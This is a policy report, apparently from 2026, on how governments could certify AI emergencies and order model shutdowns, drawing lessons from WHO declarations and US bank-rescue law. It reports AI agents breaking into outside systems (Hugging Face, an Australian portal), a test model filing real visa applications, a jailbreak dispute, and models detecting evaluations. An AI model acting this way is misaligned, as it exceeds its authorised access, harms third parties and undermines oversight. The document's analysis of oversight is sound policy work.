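| Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control (California's plan) | Only if the government's account is right | Probably, unless the company must first refuse to act | Unlikely | Unlikely where people gave access by mistake |
| President's own judgement (National Emergencies Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

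None of the cases meets the Kill Switch Act's threshold for deaths and damage or OpenAI's Critical rating. Only the National Emergencies Act covers all of them, because it leaves the meaning of "emergency" to the president. It would also cover many much less serious events. Sanders's proposed pause does not fit in the table because it does not require a triggering event.

Whether the events meet the triggers in between is uncertain, mainly because of how those triggers are worded. The Hugging Face case is the most serious of the four, and whether the Kill Switch Act covers it depends on the meaning of "structured testing". No federal proposal has a trigger written for a model that enters someone else's computers without permission and does limited damage, which happened in three of the four cases.

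### What late reporting does to a trigger

Officials cannot invoke a trigger until they learn that an event has met it. In the June case, Commerce acted three days after the models' release because Amazon's findings had reached the government. In the other cases, the government or the developer learned of the intrusion only after it had ended, so a shutdown order could not have prevented it.

An old incident still qualifies under the Kill Switch Act. But the FRONTIER Act requires a present or impending risk, so the Secretary might have no power to act on an incident reported late unless the same fault could cause another.

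A reporting deadline helps only if the countdown starts early enough. In the Hugging Face case, it might have started with the warning on 27 June or only on 20 July, when OpenAI realised what its agents had done. One of the deadlines below comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate bill from Moran that would require companies to report to the Commerce Secretary.

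| Proposed deadline | If it started on 27 June | If it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (California's plan) | 29 June | 22 July |
| 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) | 30 June | 23 July |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 4 July | 27 July |
| 15 days (Kill Switch Act) | 12 July | 4 August |

If the reporting deadlines had run from 27 June, the three shorter ones would have produced a report at least a week before the attack, and the Kill Switch Act's deadline would have fallen during it. If they had run from 20 July, all four reports would have arrived after OpenAI's public announcement.

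The later date is more realistic under the proposed laws, because the staff who saw the June warning did not think it serious enough to stop the evaluation. No deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have revealed Anthropic's breaches before its review, because the company had not recognised them until then. To catch such cases in time, a law would have to require companies to monitor their evaluations for unauthorised access and to report it before they know how serious it is.

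## What can public-health emergency declarations teach?

Late reports and uncertain evidence are familiar problems in public health, where governments have been declaring emergencies for decades. In the United States, a single official can declare a public-health emergency, which mainly releases money and relaxes rules. Internationally, countries report dangerous events to the World Health Organization (WHO), and experts advise its Director-General, who decides whether there is an emergency.

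### The American procedure

In the United States, section 319 of the Public Health Service Act allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services, rather than the president, to declare a public-health emergency. *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act, and Public Health* (Lewis and Adkins) treats section 319 as one of three frameworks behind many federal emergency powers, alongside the National Emergencies Act and the Stafford Act.

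The statute, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the Secretary determine that "a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency" or that such an emergency "otherwise exists". The second phrase covers major outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks, and is broad enough that secretaries also use it after hurricanes and wildfires.

Section 319 sets very few requirements for evidence. It does not define a public health emergency, set a number of cases or deaths, or require laboratory confirmation. The Secretary must consult "such public health officials as may be necessary" and can choose which ones. He must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours, but he does not need its approval.

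A public-health emergency determination ends after 90 days, or sooner if the Secretary declares the emergency over. The Secretary can renew it any number of times "on the basis of the same or additional facts". The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Public health emergencies* shows that Congress added the time limit and the duty to notify only in 2002.

Such a loose test would be alarming if it let the Secretary close businesses, but most of what it unlocks is help. ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a guide from the health department's preparedness office, lists the effects, including:

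- grants, contracts, investigations and access to emergency funds;
- faster hiring and extended deadlines for reports;
- looser rules on prescribing controlled drugs by telemedicine, if the Drug Enforcement Administration agrees;
- waivers of some Medicare, Medicaid and medical-privacy rules, but only if the president has also declared an emergency or disaster.

Federal quarantine powers come from a different section of the Public Health Service Act, with its own conditions. A mistaken determination under section 319 might therefore waste money and weaken some safeguards, but it would not by itself stop a company from selling its product, as an order to shut down an AI model would. That makes section 319, which does not define "public health emergency", a poor precedent for such an order.

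The rules for the Public Health Emergency Fund are more useful. Since 2019 the Secretary has been able to draw on the fund after finding only a "significant potential" for an emergency. An AI law could likewise release money for testing and investigators when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, before officials have grounds to restrict anything.

### The opioid emergency

On 26 October 2017 the acting health secretary, Eric Hargan, determined that the opioid crisis was a nationwide public health emergency. ASPR's list of determinations shows 35 renewals by 4 June 2026. One came in March 2025, when deaths were already falling, according to NHPR's *Trump administration extends opioid emergency as fentanyl deaths drop* (2025).

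In March 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. renewed the opioid emergency in a single sentence, and the only factual ground he gave was the "continued consequences" of the crisis (Kennedy, 2026). Opioids still kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so the renewals may be good policy. But in more than eight years, the 90-day limit on each declaration has not made any secretary state how far deaths would have to fall for the emergency to end.

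The FRONTIER Act's renewal rule would be stricter because it would require a finding based on current facts, whereas the health secretary can renew a declaration based on the same facts as before.

Apart from the opioid renewals, recent American determinations have mostly been for natural disasters rather than disease. From January 2025 to early August 2026, ASPR listed seven new determinations, all for storms, floods, typhoons or wildfires. HHS (2026) announced another in October for Florida and Alabama, after Hurricane Isaias. The lack of a standard of proof causes little trouble in these cases, because nobody disputes that a hurricane has happened. It would have mattered a great deal in June, when Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about whether a jailbreak was dangerous.

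### How the World Health Organization decides

The international health rules originally covered a fixed list of diseases. The 1969 Regulations listed six, and later amendments cut these to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. This list did not help with a new disease like SARS, a deadly lung infection that spread between countries in 2003. *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (2024) traces the 2005 revision of the Regulations to the weaknesses that SARS exposed. The revised rules combine a short list with a general test for everything else.

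1. National officials assess an urgent event within 48 hours of learning about it. They must always notify WHO of four diseases, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.
2. For other events, officials answer the four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment.
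3. The Director-General considers whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". It must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. He consults the affected country.
4. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises him on whether the event qualifies and what countries should do about it. If the affected country already agrees that there is an emergency, he can declare it before the committee meets.
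5. The Director-General makes the decision and issues temporary recommendations. These are not binding, and they expire after three months unless he extends them.

WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify them, so it does not have to wait for a reluctant country to report.

The four questions determine only whether a country must report an event. A mistaken report does little harm, so officials can answer quickly and with limited evidence. Two yes answers are enough to require a report, so officials may have to report an event that has not yet done serious harm.

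A rough AI version of the test would have caught incidents that the proposed shutdown laws might miss. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the known damage was limited, but two of the test's answers would have been yes, because the event was unusual and the agents might have entered other companies' servers too. The Australian portal breach would also have qualified, because it was unusual and had already crossed a border. Neither result would have justified a shutdown, but OpenAI would have had to tell a government what it knew about each incident. It could have done so only after noticing what its agents had done.

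### The record from 2009 to 2022

WHO's speed has varied enormously. The table counts the days from the first notice that WHO received to the declaration of an international emergency.

| Outbreak | First notice to WHO | Declaration | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
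| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |

The fastest of these declarations, for H1N1, brought accusations of overreaction. The virus was milder than many experts had feared, governments were left with surplus vaccine, and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly questioned whether drug companies had influenced WHO's advisers. In 2011, a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reported that it had found no evidence of commercial influence. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names of Emergency Committee members secret during the emergency, which made the suspicion hard to answer.

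H1N1 was also deadlier than it looked at the time. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but in 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed roughly 284,000 people in its first year. Anyone who judged the declaration by the early count would have underestimated how serious the pandemic was.

By the time WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014, more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. In 2015, an independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking concluded that WHO's delay in declaring the emergency was significant and unjustifiable.

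Declaring an emergency took even longer in the next large Ebola epidemic. The Emergency Committee declined to recommend a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, the last time after the virus had reached Uganda. Members worried that a declaration would lead countries to close borders and restrict trade, which could hurt the local economy and the response. They recommended one in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. By then more than 1,600 people had died.

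The committee's fears about border closures were reasonable, but they had little to do with whether the outbreak met the definition of an emergency. If a committee weighs the danger together with the likely reaction to a declaration, outsiders cannot tell which of the two explains a decision not to declare. AI advisers would also be tempted to consider the reaction if they knew that their finding could cut a company's value by billions of dollars.

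An early emergency declaration gives officials more time to respond, but this helps only if they have plans ready. With COVID-19, WHO's emergency committee split on 22 and 23 January 2020 over whether to recommend a declaration, then recommended one a week later. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. The panel also criticized governments, many of which did little through February even after the declaration. The US health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January, but widespread restrictions in the United States did not begin until March.

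In July 2022 the World Health Organization's committee on mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, again failed to agree, with nine members opposing an emergency declaration and six supporting it. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency anyway. Even critics of his judgement knew how the experts had divided and who was responsible for the decision.

### A second level of alarm

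WHO could either declare an international emergency or issue no formal alert, even when an event was serious but not quite extraordinary. Many experts thought this was a mistake. Stocking's panel recommended an intermediate level in 2015, and the COVID-19 committee asked WHO to consider one in January 2020, while its members were still divided over whether to declare an emergency.

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024. European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the changes line by line. They create a "pandemic emergency", which Health Policy Watch's *The world has won new regulations to protect against pandemics finally passed* describes as the highest level of alarm. The Director-General declares it through the same procedure as an ordinary international emergency. To qualify, an infectious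 disease must meet four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or there is a high risk that it will;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will;
- it requires rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

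Because a high risk is enough for the first three conditions, even the top level is partly a pre-harm trigger.

The new tier only partly addresses the critics' concerns, because it sits above an international emergency and they had wanted a warning level below it. Member states considered such a level, an "early action alert," but rejected it. The United States rejected the whole package of amendments in July 2025.

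### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

WHO used the two-level system on 17 May 2026, when Director-General Tedros declared the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. According to WHO (2026), he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee. He had consulted both countries' health ministers and cited the need for urgent action.

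The evidence was thinner than for earlier Ebola declarations. TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026) lists 8 confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, 80 suspected deaths, and 2 confirmed cases in Uganda's capital, Kampala. At least four health workers had died. The virus species responsible, Bundibugyo, had no approved vaccine or specific treatment.

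WHO treated its uncertainty about the outbreak's size as a reason to act, and Tedros declared the emergency without waiting for a better count. Laboratories had found the virus in 8 of the first 13 samples, or 62%. When so many early tests are positive, health workers are probably missing many cases, and the confirmed total is a poor guide to the true size of the outbreak.

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports that the committee met two days after the declaration. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* reports that the committee rated the risk as high nationally and regionally but low globally. That assessment fits the lower of the two alert levels. In late November, after another committee meeting, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations and called for better security and faster research.

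### What AI law could borrow

The easiest feature of WHO's rules to copy would be the one that Gomez and colleagues cite, a short list of events that must always be reported. AI companies should have to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and also a model's unauthorised entry into a computer system, which happened repeatedly in 2026. The history of the Regulations is a warning against relying on a list alone, because AI systems change much faster than diseases do. A few general questions, like those in Annex 2, could catch events that the list leaves out.

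The government should also be able to act on an outsider's report, as WHO can. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the July attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. If officials could require every large developer to check its logs after such a report, they might identify the source within a day or two.

Separating advice from decisions, as WHO does, would help in disputes like the one over Fable 5. Technical advisers would publish their view of whether the model was dangerous, including any disagreement among them, and an accountable official would then weigh the drawbacks of restricting it and decide. If the Commerce Department's testers had published their findings on the model's safeguards in June, the public could have seen whether Commerce was following their advice.

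Expert advice can come after the decision. In May, Tedros acted alone and had experts reviewing the situation within two days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could wait up to 40 days for a ruling on a provisional order. A quick expert review could expose an obvious mistake much sooner, though it would not replace the hearing.

Tiers are worth copying if each level triggers different actions. The useful addition for AI would be a lower level like the one WHO's members refused to create. At that level, a developer might have to preserve its records and give government testers access to its model, but could keep selling the model.

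Fixed terms are also worth having, but the opioid emergency suggests that each renewal should require current evidence and a statement of what would end the declared emergency.

### Where the comparison fails

Independent laboratories can test a blood sample for a pathogen without permission from anyone with a financial interest in the virus, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. Testing can also rule out a case, as it did in May for a suspected patient in Kinshasa. AI models are harder to test independently. Outside testers usually need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model, and they have to allow for disputes over scoring and for models that detect when they are being tested.

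Falling case counts usually show that an epidemic is ending. WHO normally considers an Ebola outbreak over 42 days after the last patient recovers or dies, which is twice the longest incubation period. A dangerous AI capability has no incubation period on which to base a similar wait. A model that can break into well-protected computers will still be able to do so after 42 days without a reported incident, and some intrusions may have gone undetected. Officials could count AI incidents, but they would need much better reporting before they could trust a decline.

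The most important difference between an outbreak and an AI emergency is that no one has a commercial stake in a pathogen as its owner. Governments have reasons to play down an outbreak, including tourism and trade, and China was slow to report SARS. But an AI developer earns money from the product under investigation, holds most of the evidence about it, and can take the government to court. An AI law therefore needs penalties for hiding evidence and a fair way for companies to challenge mistakes.

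An AI emergency can also be easier to stop than an Ebola outbreak, because the model's owner may be able to shut it down. OpenAI, for example, could deactivate the research prototype that had attacked Hugging Face. Shutting down the owner's copy is no longer enough once thieves copy the model's weights or a company publishes them, and the problem then becomes much more like an epidemic.

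## What can financial systemic-risk decisions teach?

Like an AI developer, and unlike a virus, a failing bank has owners who can sue and holds most of the evidence about its own condition. Its collapse can spread if customers of other banks panic and withdraw their money, so officials may have only a weekend to act. Much of what they know is confidential, and publishing it could start the run they want to prevent. US law deals with this by dividing the decision among several bodies that must put their findings in writing.

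### The systemic risk exception

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 and takes over failed banks. Since 1991 it has had to handle each failure in the way that costs its insurance fund least, even if customers with larger deposits lose money. The systemic risk exception lifts that rule. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), for the exception to apply, the Treasury Secretary must determine that following the rule would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability", and that another course would avoid or reduce them.

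Before the Secretary can do this, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the central bank, must recommend it in writing, and the Secretary must consult the president. If every seat is filled, two-thirds means four of the five FDIC directors and five of the seven Federal Reserve governors. The Secretary then has three days to notify Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review the decision. The banking industry pays for any loss through a special charge.

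The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) counts six uses of the systemic-risk exception, five of them during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. In three of the six, the planned help never took effect. Wachovia, for example, found a buyer that needed no FDIC money. Officials also stretched the exception to justify two programmes open to healthy banks, so in 2010 Congress limited it to banks that the FDIC has taken over. Officials could likewise stretch a power to stop one dangerous AI model unless the law limits each order to a named model.

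### The weekend of 10 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on a Friday. About 88% of its deposits were uninsured. Customers were also pulling their money out of Signature Bank in New York. The timeline below comes from a preliminary review GAO published that April.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 March, evening | The Federal Reserve warns the FDIC that Silicon Valley Bank may fail, and agency heads begin informal talks |
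| Friday 10 March | California closes the bank |
| Saturday 11 March | Staff start work on a recommendation to use the exception |
| Sunday 12 March, 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve Board meets and approves the recommendation |
| 5:00 to 5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board approves its own |
| 5:56 p.m. | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen signs the determinations |
| 6:15 p.m. | The agencies announce that all deposits at both banks are safe |
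| Monday 13 March | Both banks open for business, and the Treasury notifies Congress |

The formal steps took less than five hours, after about two days of preparation. Both boards were unanimous and gave six reasons: withdrawals would spread, other banks would run short of cash, lending would shrink, businesses would be unable to pay their staff, markets would lose confidence, and the wider economy would suffer. Supervisors had spent the weekend asking banks for live figures on withdrawals, which outsiders could not have obtained.

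The FDIC's board also prepared for a failure that had not happened. *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation* (Tetrick, 2023), the staff memo for the vote, covered a third bank, First Republic, which was still open. The board approved action there only if First Republic went into receivership, meaning the FDIC took it over. First Republic survived the weekend and failed on 1 May. Officials could also agree in advance on AI restrictions that would apply only if, say, someone stole a model's weights.

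The FDIC estimates that protecting the uninsured deposits cost $16.7 billion, which it set out to recover from 110 banks. GAO concluded in January 2025 that the intervention "likely helped prevent further financial instability". Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed in the week after the intervention and then stabilised. But the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending programme the same evening as the intervention, and GAO could not separate the effects of the two. Expected stock-market volatility had also risen less than in several episodes in 2022, which could mean either that officials stopped a crisis early or that none was coming.

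The Congressional Research Service leans slightly towards doubting that the exception was needed. It says that two mid-sized bank failures in isolation posed little risk, and that broad discretion can give officials "itchy trigger fingers". After 22 months, with daily market data and access to the agencies' files, GAO still could not say what would have happened without the exception. Reviewers of an AI shutdown would probably have much less evidence, so an AI law should not rely on a later review to show whether an order was a false alarm.

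Congress has since asked for more thorough reviews. Section 905 of the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), approved in July, widens GAO's task and requires a failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision. Holland & Knight (2026) identifies the section as the Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act. The House-passed version (*Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act*, 2025) gave GAO 60 days for its first report and another 180 for a second. Two reports would also suit an AI emergency, because the second could use evidence that took months to collect.

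### Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act

The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 spread panic through markets, and the FDIC had no power to take the firm over. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 fills that gap by letting the Treasury Secretary appoint the FDIC to take over a failing financial company and wind it up. This power is closer to an AI shutdown than the systemic risk exception is, because the owners can lose their business against their will.

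The Secretary again needs two-thirds votes from two bodies, usually the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. For a stockbroker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC, and for an insurer, the head of the Federal Insurance Office must agree. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* then requires the Secretary to make seven findings:

- the company has defaulted or is in danger of it;
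- its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability;
- no private alternative can prevent the default;
- the effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the benefit to stability;
- a takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, taking account of its cost to the Treasury and the risk of encouraging recklessness;
- a regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt that is subject to such an order;
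- the company meets the law's definition of a financial company.

If the company's directors object, the Secretary must petition a federal court in Washington. Under the U.S. Code, the petition is sealed and the company can oppose it at a confidential hearing. The judge considers only whether the Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in finding that the company is a financial company in danger of default. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the government wins automatically. If the judge rules against the Secretary, the Secretary can amend the petition and refile it immediately.

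The company can appeal, but no court may suspend the takeover in the meantime. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition risks five years in prison. Within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment, the Secretary must tell congressional leaders why he acted. The appointment lasts three years, with limited extensions.

Anthropic's draft bill also requires the government to go before a judge before it acts, but Title II limits how long the judge can delay the action. That speed puts the company at a disadvantage, because the judge has one day to read the evidence and cannot review the Secretary's prediction that the failure would spread, which may be the weakest part of the Secretary's case.

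No Treasury Secretary has ever used Title II. Dodd Frank Update quotes an FDIC chairman saying that the agency is ready to apply its framework for large firms "should the need arise". Congress used the voting rule again for emergency guarantee programmes, which require two-thirds votes and the Secretary's written consent under the U.S. Code (2023). But no large company's lawyers have contested the 24-hour hearing, so it is an untested model for AI.

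### What MetLife's victory shows about findings

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can designate a company that is not a bank as systemically important, which puts it under Federal Reserve supervision. In December 2014 the council designated MetLife, a large life insurer, by nine votes to one. The dissenter was the member whom the law requires to have insurance expertise.

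MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation as arbitrary and capricious. The council had said in its published guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. Instead, it assumed that MetLife was already in distress and asked what would follow, without properly estimating the losses to other firms. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife, although heavy new costs could weaken the company.

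There is a reasonable argument against requiring an estimate of likelihood. Few people expected the insurer AIG to nearly collapse in 2008, and a regulator that had to show failure was likely might have left it alone. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court ruled on the question. The council added likelihood and cost to its guidance in 2019 and removed them in 2023.

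For AI, the danger is an order that describes a frightening possibility, such as a model that "could help attack a power grid," without addressing how likely an attack is or how the restriction would affect hospitals or security teams that rely on the model. Courts would apply the same test to final orders under the FRONTIER Act. If the Commerce Department's published methods called for an estimate of likelihood and the Secretary skipped it, a developer could make MetLife's argument. The June order against Anthropic would have been hard to defend on this ground, since the letter did not mention cybersecurity.

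The finding could give likelihood as a range, since experts disagree too widely about AI risks to support a precise figure. It could also give the reasons for the range and the evidence that would change it. Congress should require by statute that the finding address both likelihood and cost, because each administration can rewrite guidance.

### Three keys for an AI order

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each leave the decision to one Secretary. A law modeled on the bank rules would require three approvals. Two expert bodies would each have to recommend an order by a two-thirds vote before a Secretary could issue it.

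| Key | Plausible holder | Counterpart in banking | Finding to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A board running the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | FDIC board | What the model did or can do, how testers confirmed it, and whether other available models can do the same |
| Exposure | A panel at the agency that protects the likely target | Federal Reserve Board | Who could be harmed, how likely and how soon, and why the developer cannot fix the problem in time |
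| Decision | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the president | Treasury Secretary | Why ordinary law is not enough, why the benefit justifies the cost, and what would end the order |

The holder of the exposure key would depend on the danger, much as Title II changes who votes on stockbrokers and insurers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could hold it for an attack on computer networks, and the health department for help in making a biological weapon. The capability key needs more reform because the Center is part of the Commerce Department. Its board would need protection from the Secretary, or he would in practice hold two keys.

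The clock would also have to differ from the one in banking. Regulators in 2023 could work through Saturday and Sunday because the banks were shut and would not open until Monday. An AI model runs all week. The law would have to create a weekend artificially, with a short hold that limits the model while officials look at the evidence. A possible timetable is:

- At the start, on a credible report from a developer, a victim or a tester, the Secretary alone can impose a hold. It makes the developer preserve its records, give testers access and cut the model's agents off from outside systems.
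- Within 48 hours, both expert bodies vote.
- Within 72 hours, the Secretary signs an order or lets the model go.
- Within 96 hours, a judge holds a sealed hearing on whether the evidence supports the capability finding and whether the law covers the model. The hold ends then, whatever the outcome. A fuller review of likelihood and cost follows within weeks.

Under Title II's rule, an AI order would take effect if the judge did not rule in time. That is sensible for a few days but not for months, so an order that takes effect this way should expire after perhaps two weeks unless a court approves it.

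Under this timetable, a court would have reviewed the June restrictions on Fable 5 by the fourth day, but they went 18 days without review. The order might never have reached a court, because if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not get from other models, the first key would probably not have turned.

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder test because OpenAI's agents were loose for four days. Even if someone had reported them in the first hour, a full order could have come too late, and only the hold could have limited the damage.

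### Examiners, shared evidence and moral hazard

Bank regulators had much better information than AI officials have. Banks file detailed accounts every quarter, examiners can inspect their internal records, and regulators can compare all banks by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. AI has no equivalent of capital and no permanent corps of examiners. The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei proposes would supply part of what is missing. Without something like them, the holders of the first two keys would have to base their votes on what the developer chose to show them.

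Even experienced examiners can be slow. GAO's *March 2023 Bank Failures* reports that Signature Bank had a "satisfactory" rating through 2021, and that the FDIC downgraded it only on the day before it closed. In 2011, GAO had warned that rules based on capital might reveal problems too late, because capital falls after a bank is already in trouble. It recommended triggers tied to unsafe practices, but regulators never adopted them. An AI emergency trigger based on confirmed harm has the same defect. Officials could act much earlier on an unsafe practice, such as a developer repeatedly ignoring alerts from its own monitoring.

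Regulators also need quick access. Orrick's *FDIC's Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026) describes a plan to charge large banks less for deposit insurance if they show they can rapidly open their data or internal systems to the FDIC before a failure. Similarly, AI developers could receive lighter routine audits if they show in a drill that they can give government testers a model and its logs within hours.

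A more basic objection is that the three keys are not independent opinions. In 2023 FDIC and Federal Reserve staff exchanged drafts and analysis all weekend, and FDIC directors learned from the FDIC memo before they voted that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary expected to agree. That cooperation made a fast decision possible but makes the unanimous votes less reassuring. In an AI case all three officials might rely on one company's logs or one jailbreak report, and their agreement would then add little. The exposure key should therefore require some evidence that the developer did not supply, such as a victim's server records.

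Moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses, is a serious drawback of bank rescues. Large depositors who expect another rescue have less reason to care how their bank behaves. Shutting down an AI model does not protect a careless developer from losses, so it creates little moral hazard unless the government promises compensation. Compensation might be fair when a court finds that an order had no basis, but a general promise would let a company profit from releasing a model it should have held back.

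The prospect of a shutdown also gives the developer a reason to hide evidence and its competitors a reason to exaggerate it, so testers should reproduce a rival's claim before any vote. Officials would face pressure not to act, because a popular model's users would want the government to stay out, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's depositors badly wanted it to step in. Two AI boards might therefore take much longer to agree than the bank regulators did. If either board failed to vote by the deadline, the hold should lapse, and its members should have to explain to Congress why they had not decided.

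## Who should certify an AI emergency?

Whoever certifies an AI emergency must find out what a system did or can do, and then decide whether that justifies an extraordinary measure. An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how different these jobs are. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

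An engineer with the logs can establish all of these facts. But engineers have no special authority to decide whether they justify a warning, new limits on the model or no action, because that depends on how much risk the public should accept and what drawbacks the limits would have.

Many emergency systems separate the technical assessment from the decision to act. WHO's experts advise and its Director-General decides, and two bank regulators must recommend a rescue before the Treasury Secretary can approve it. Voters can punish a government for a bad decision, but the technical findings should be the same whoever wins the election. A separate finding also gives judges something to check. The separation is never perfect, because a tester who calls a risk "serious" has already judged how much risk matters. A law could reduce this problem by asking testers for specifics, such as what the model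 did, in how many attempts, and whether a second team could repeat the result.

### Comparing the candidates

The table assumes a power to stop a company from running a model. The entries are rough judgements.

| Certifier | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | Hours | Depends on advisers | Low | Voters and Congress | Can declare an emergency, but needs a statute for the order |
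| Cabinet secretary | Hours to days | A department's staff | Low, because the president can dismiss secretaries | Congressional hearings | Would probably need a new statute |
| Judge, on an agency's application | Days, or less with a strict deadline | Relies on both sides' experts | High | Written rulings and appeals | Strong if a statute sets the procedure |
| Independent technical body | Days, if it already has access | Highest | Depends on its funding and protection from dismissal | Weak, unless it publishes its findings | Safer for giving advice than for issuing orders |
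| State governor or agency | Hours | Usually limited | Free of Washington, but open to local pressure | State voters and legislature | Broad state laws, with federal limits |
| Congress | Usually months | Hearings and staff | Independent of the president, but open to lobbying | Voters | Strongest |

The president can act fastest, and current law already leaves the declaration to him. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a single decision-maker in 1788, when he praised the "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" of one person. But nobody has to check the facts before the president declares an emergency.

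The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act assign certification to a cabinet secretary, who has specialist staff and must answer questions in Congress. This adds expertise but not much independence.

Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge's approval. Federal judges have secure jobs and no stake in the AI race, but they can't investigate a model themselves. To avoid delay in an emergency, surveillance law lets the attorney general approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent, provided the attorney general applies to a judge within seven days. An AI law could similarly let a secretary restrict a model first and defend the decision in court within days.

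Kevin Frazier wants independent findings from a technical body before a governor uses emergency powers, and Dario Amodei wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds. Such a body would know the most about AI but be the least answerable to voters. In cases such as *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court has also limited Congress's ability to protect agency heads from dismissal. A body that publishes findings and leaves the orders to a secretary would be less exposed to a legal challenge than one that shuts down models itself.

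Bernie Sanders wants Congress to decide. Congress can act quickly after a visible disaster, as it did when it authorised military force three days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but a danger that only testers can see is unlikely to create the same urgency. Congress also cannot punish a named company by statute, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that impose punishment without a trial. It is better suited to writing the trigger in advance and questioning the certifier afterwards. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the technology companies.

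The best arrangement is probably for a technical body to find the facts, a secretary to decide, and a judge to review the order within days. This resembles the three-key design based on banking law, and it needs a technical body capable of finding the facts.

### Who could find the facts today?

The obvious candidate to certify an AI emergency is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says CAISSI examined Fable 5's safeguards in June. But CAISSI generally needs a developer's cooperation to test a model, because no federal law requires companies to submit their models for testing.

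The Center has also had little money for such a large job. Congress allotted up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. Bullock explains that the Great American AI Act, the draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, would provide $100 million a year and let the Center write binding rules. He argues that the government cannot build this kind of expertise in a few months, so it has to start before the expertise is needed.

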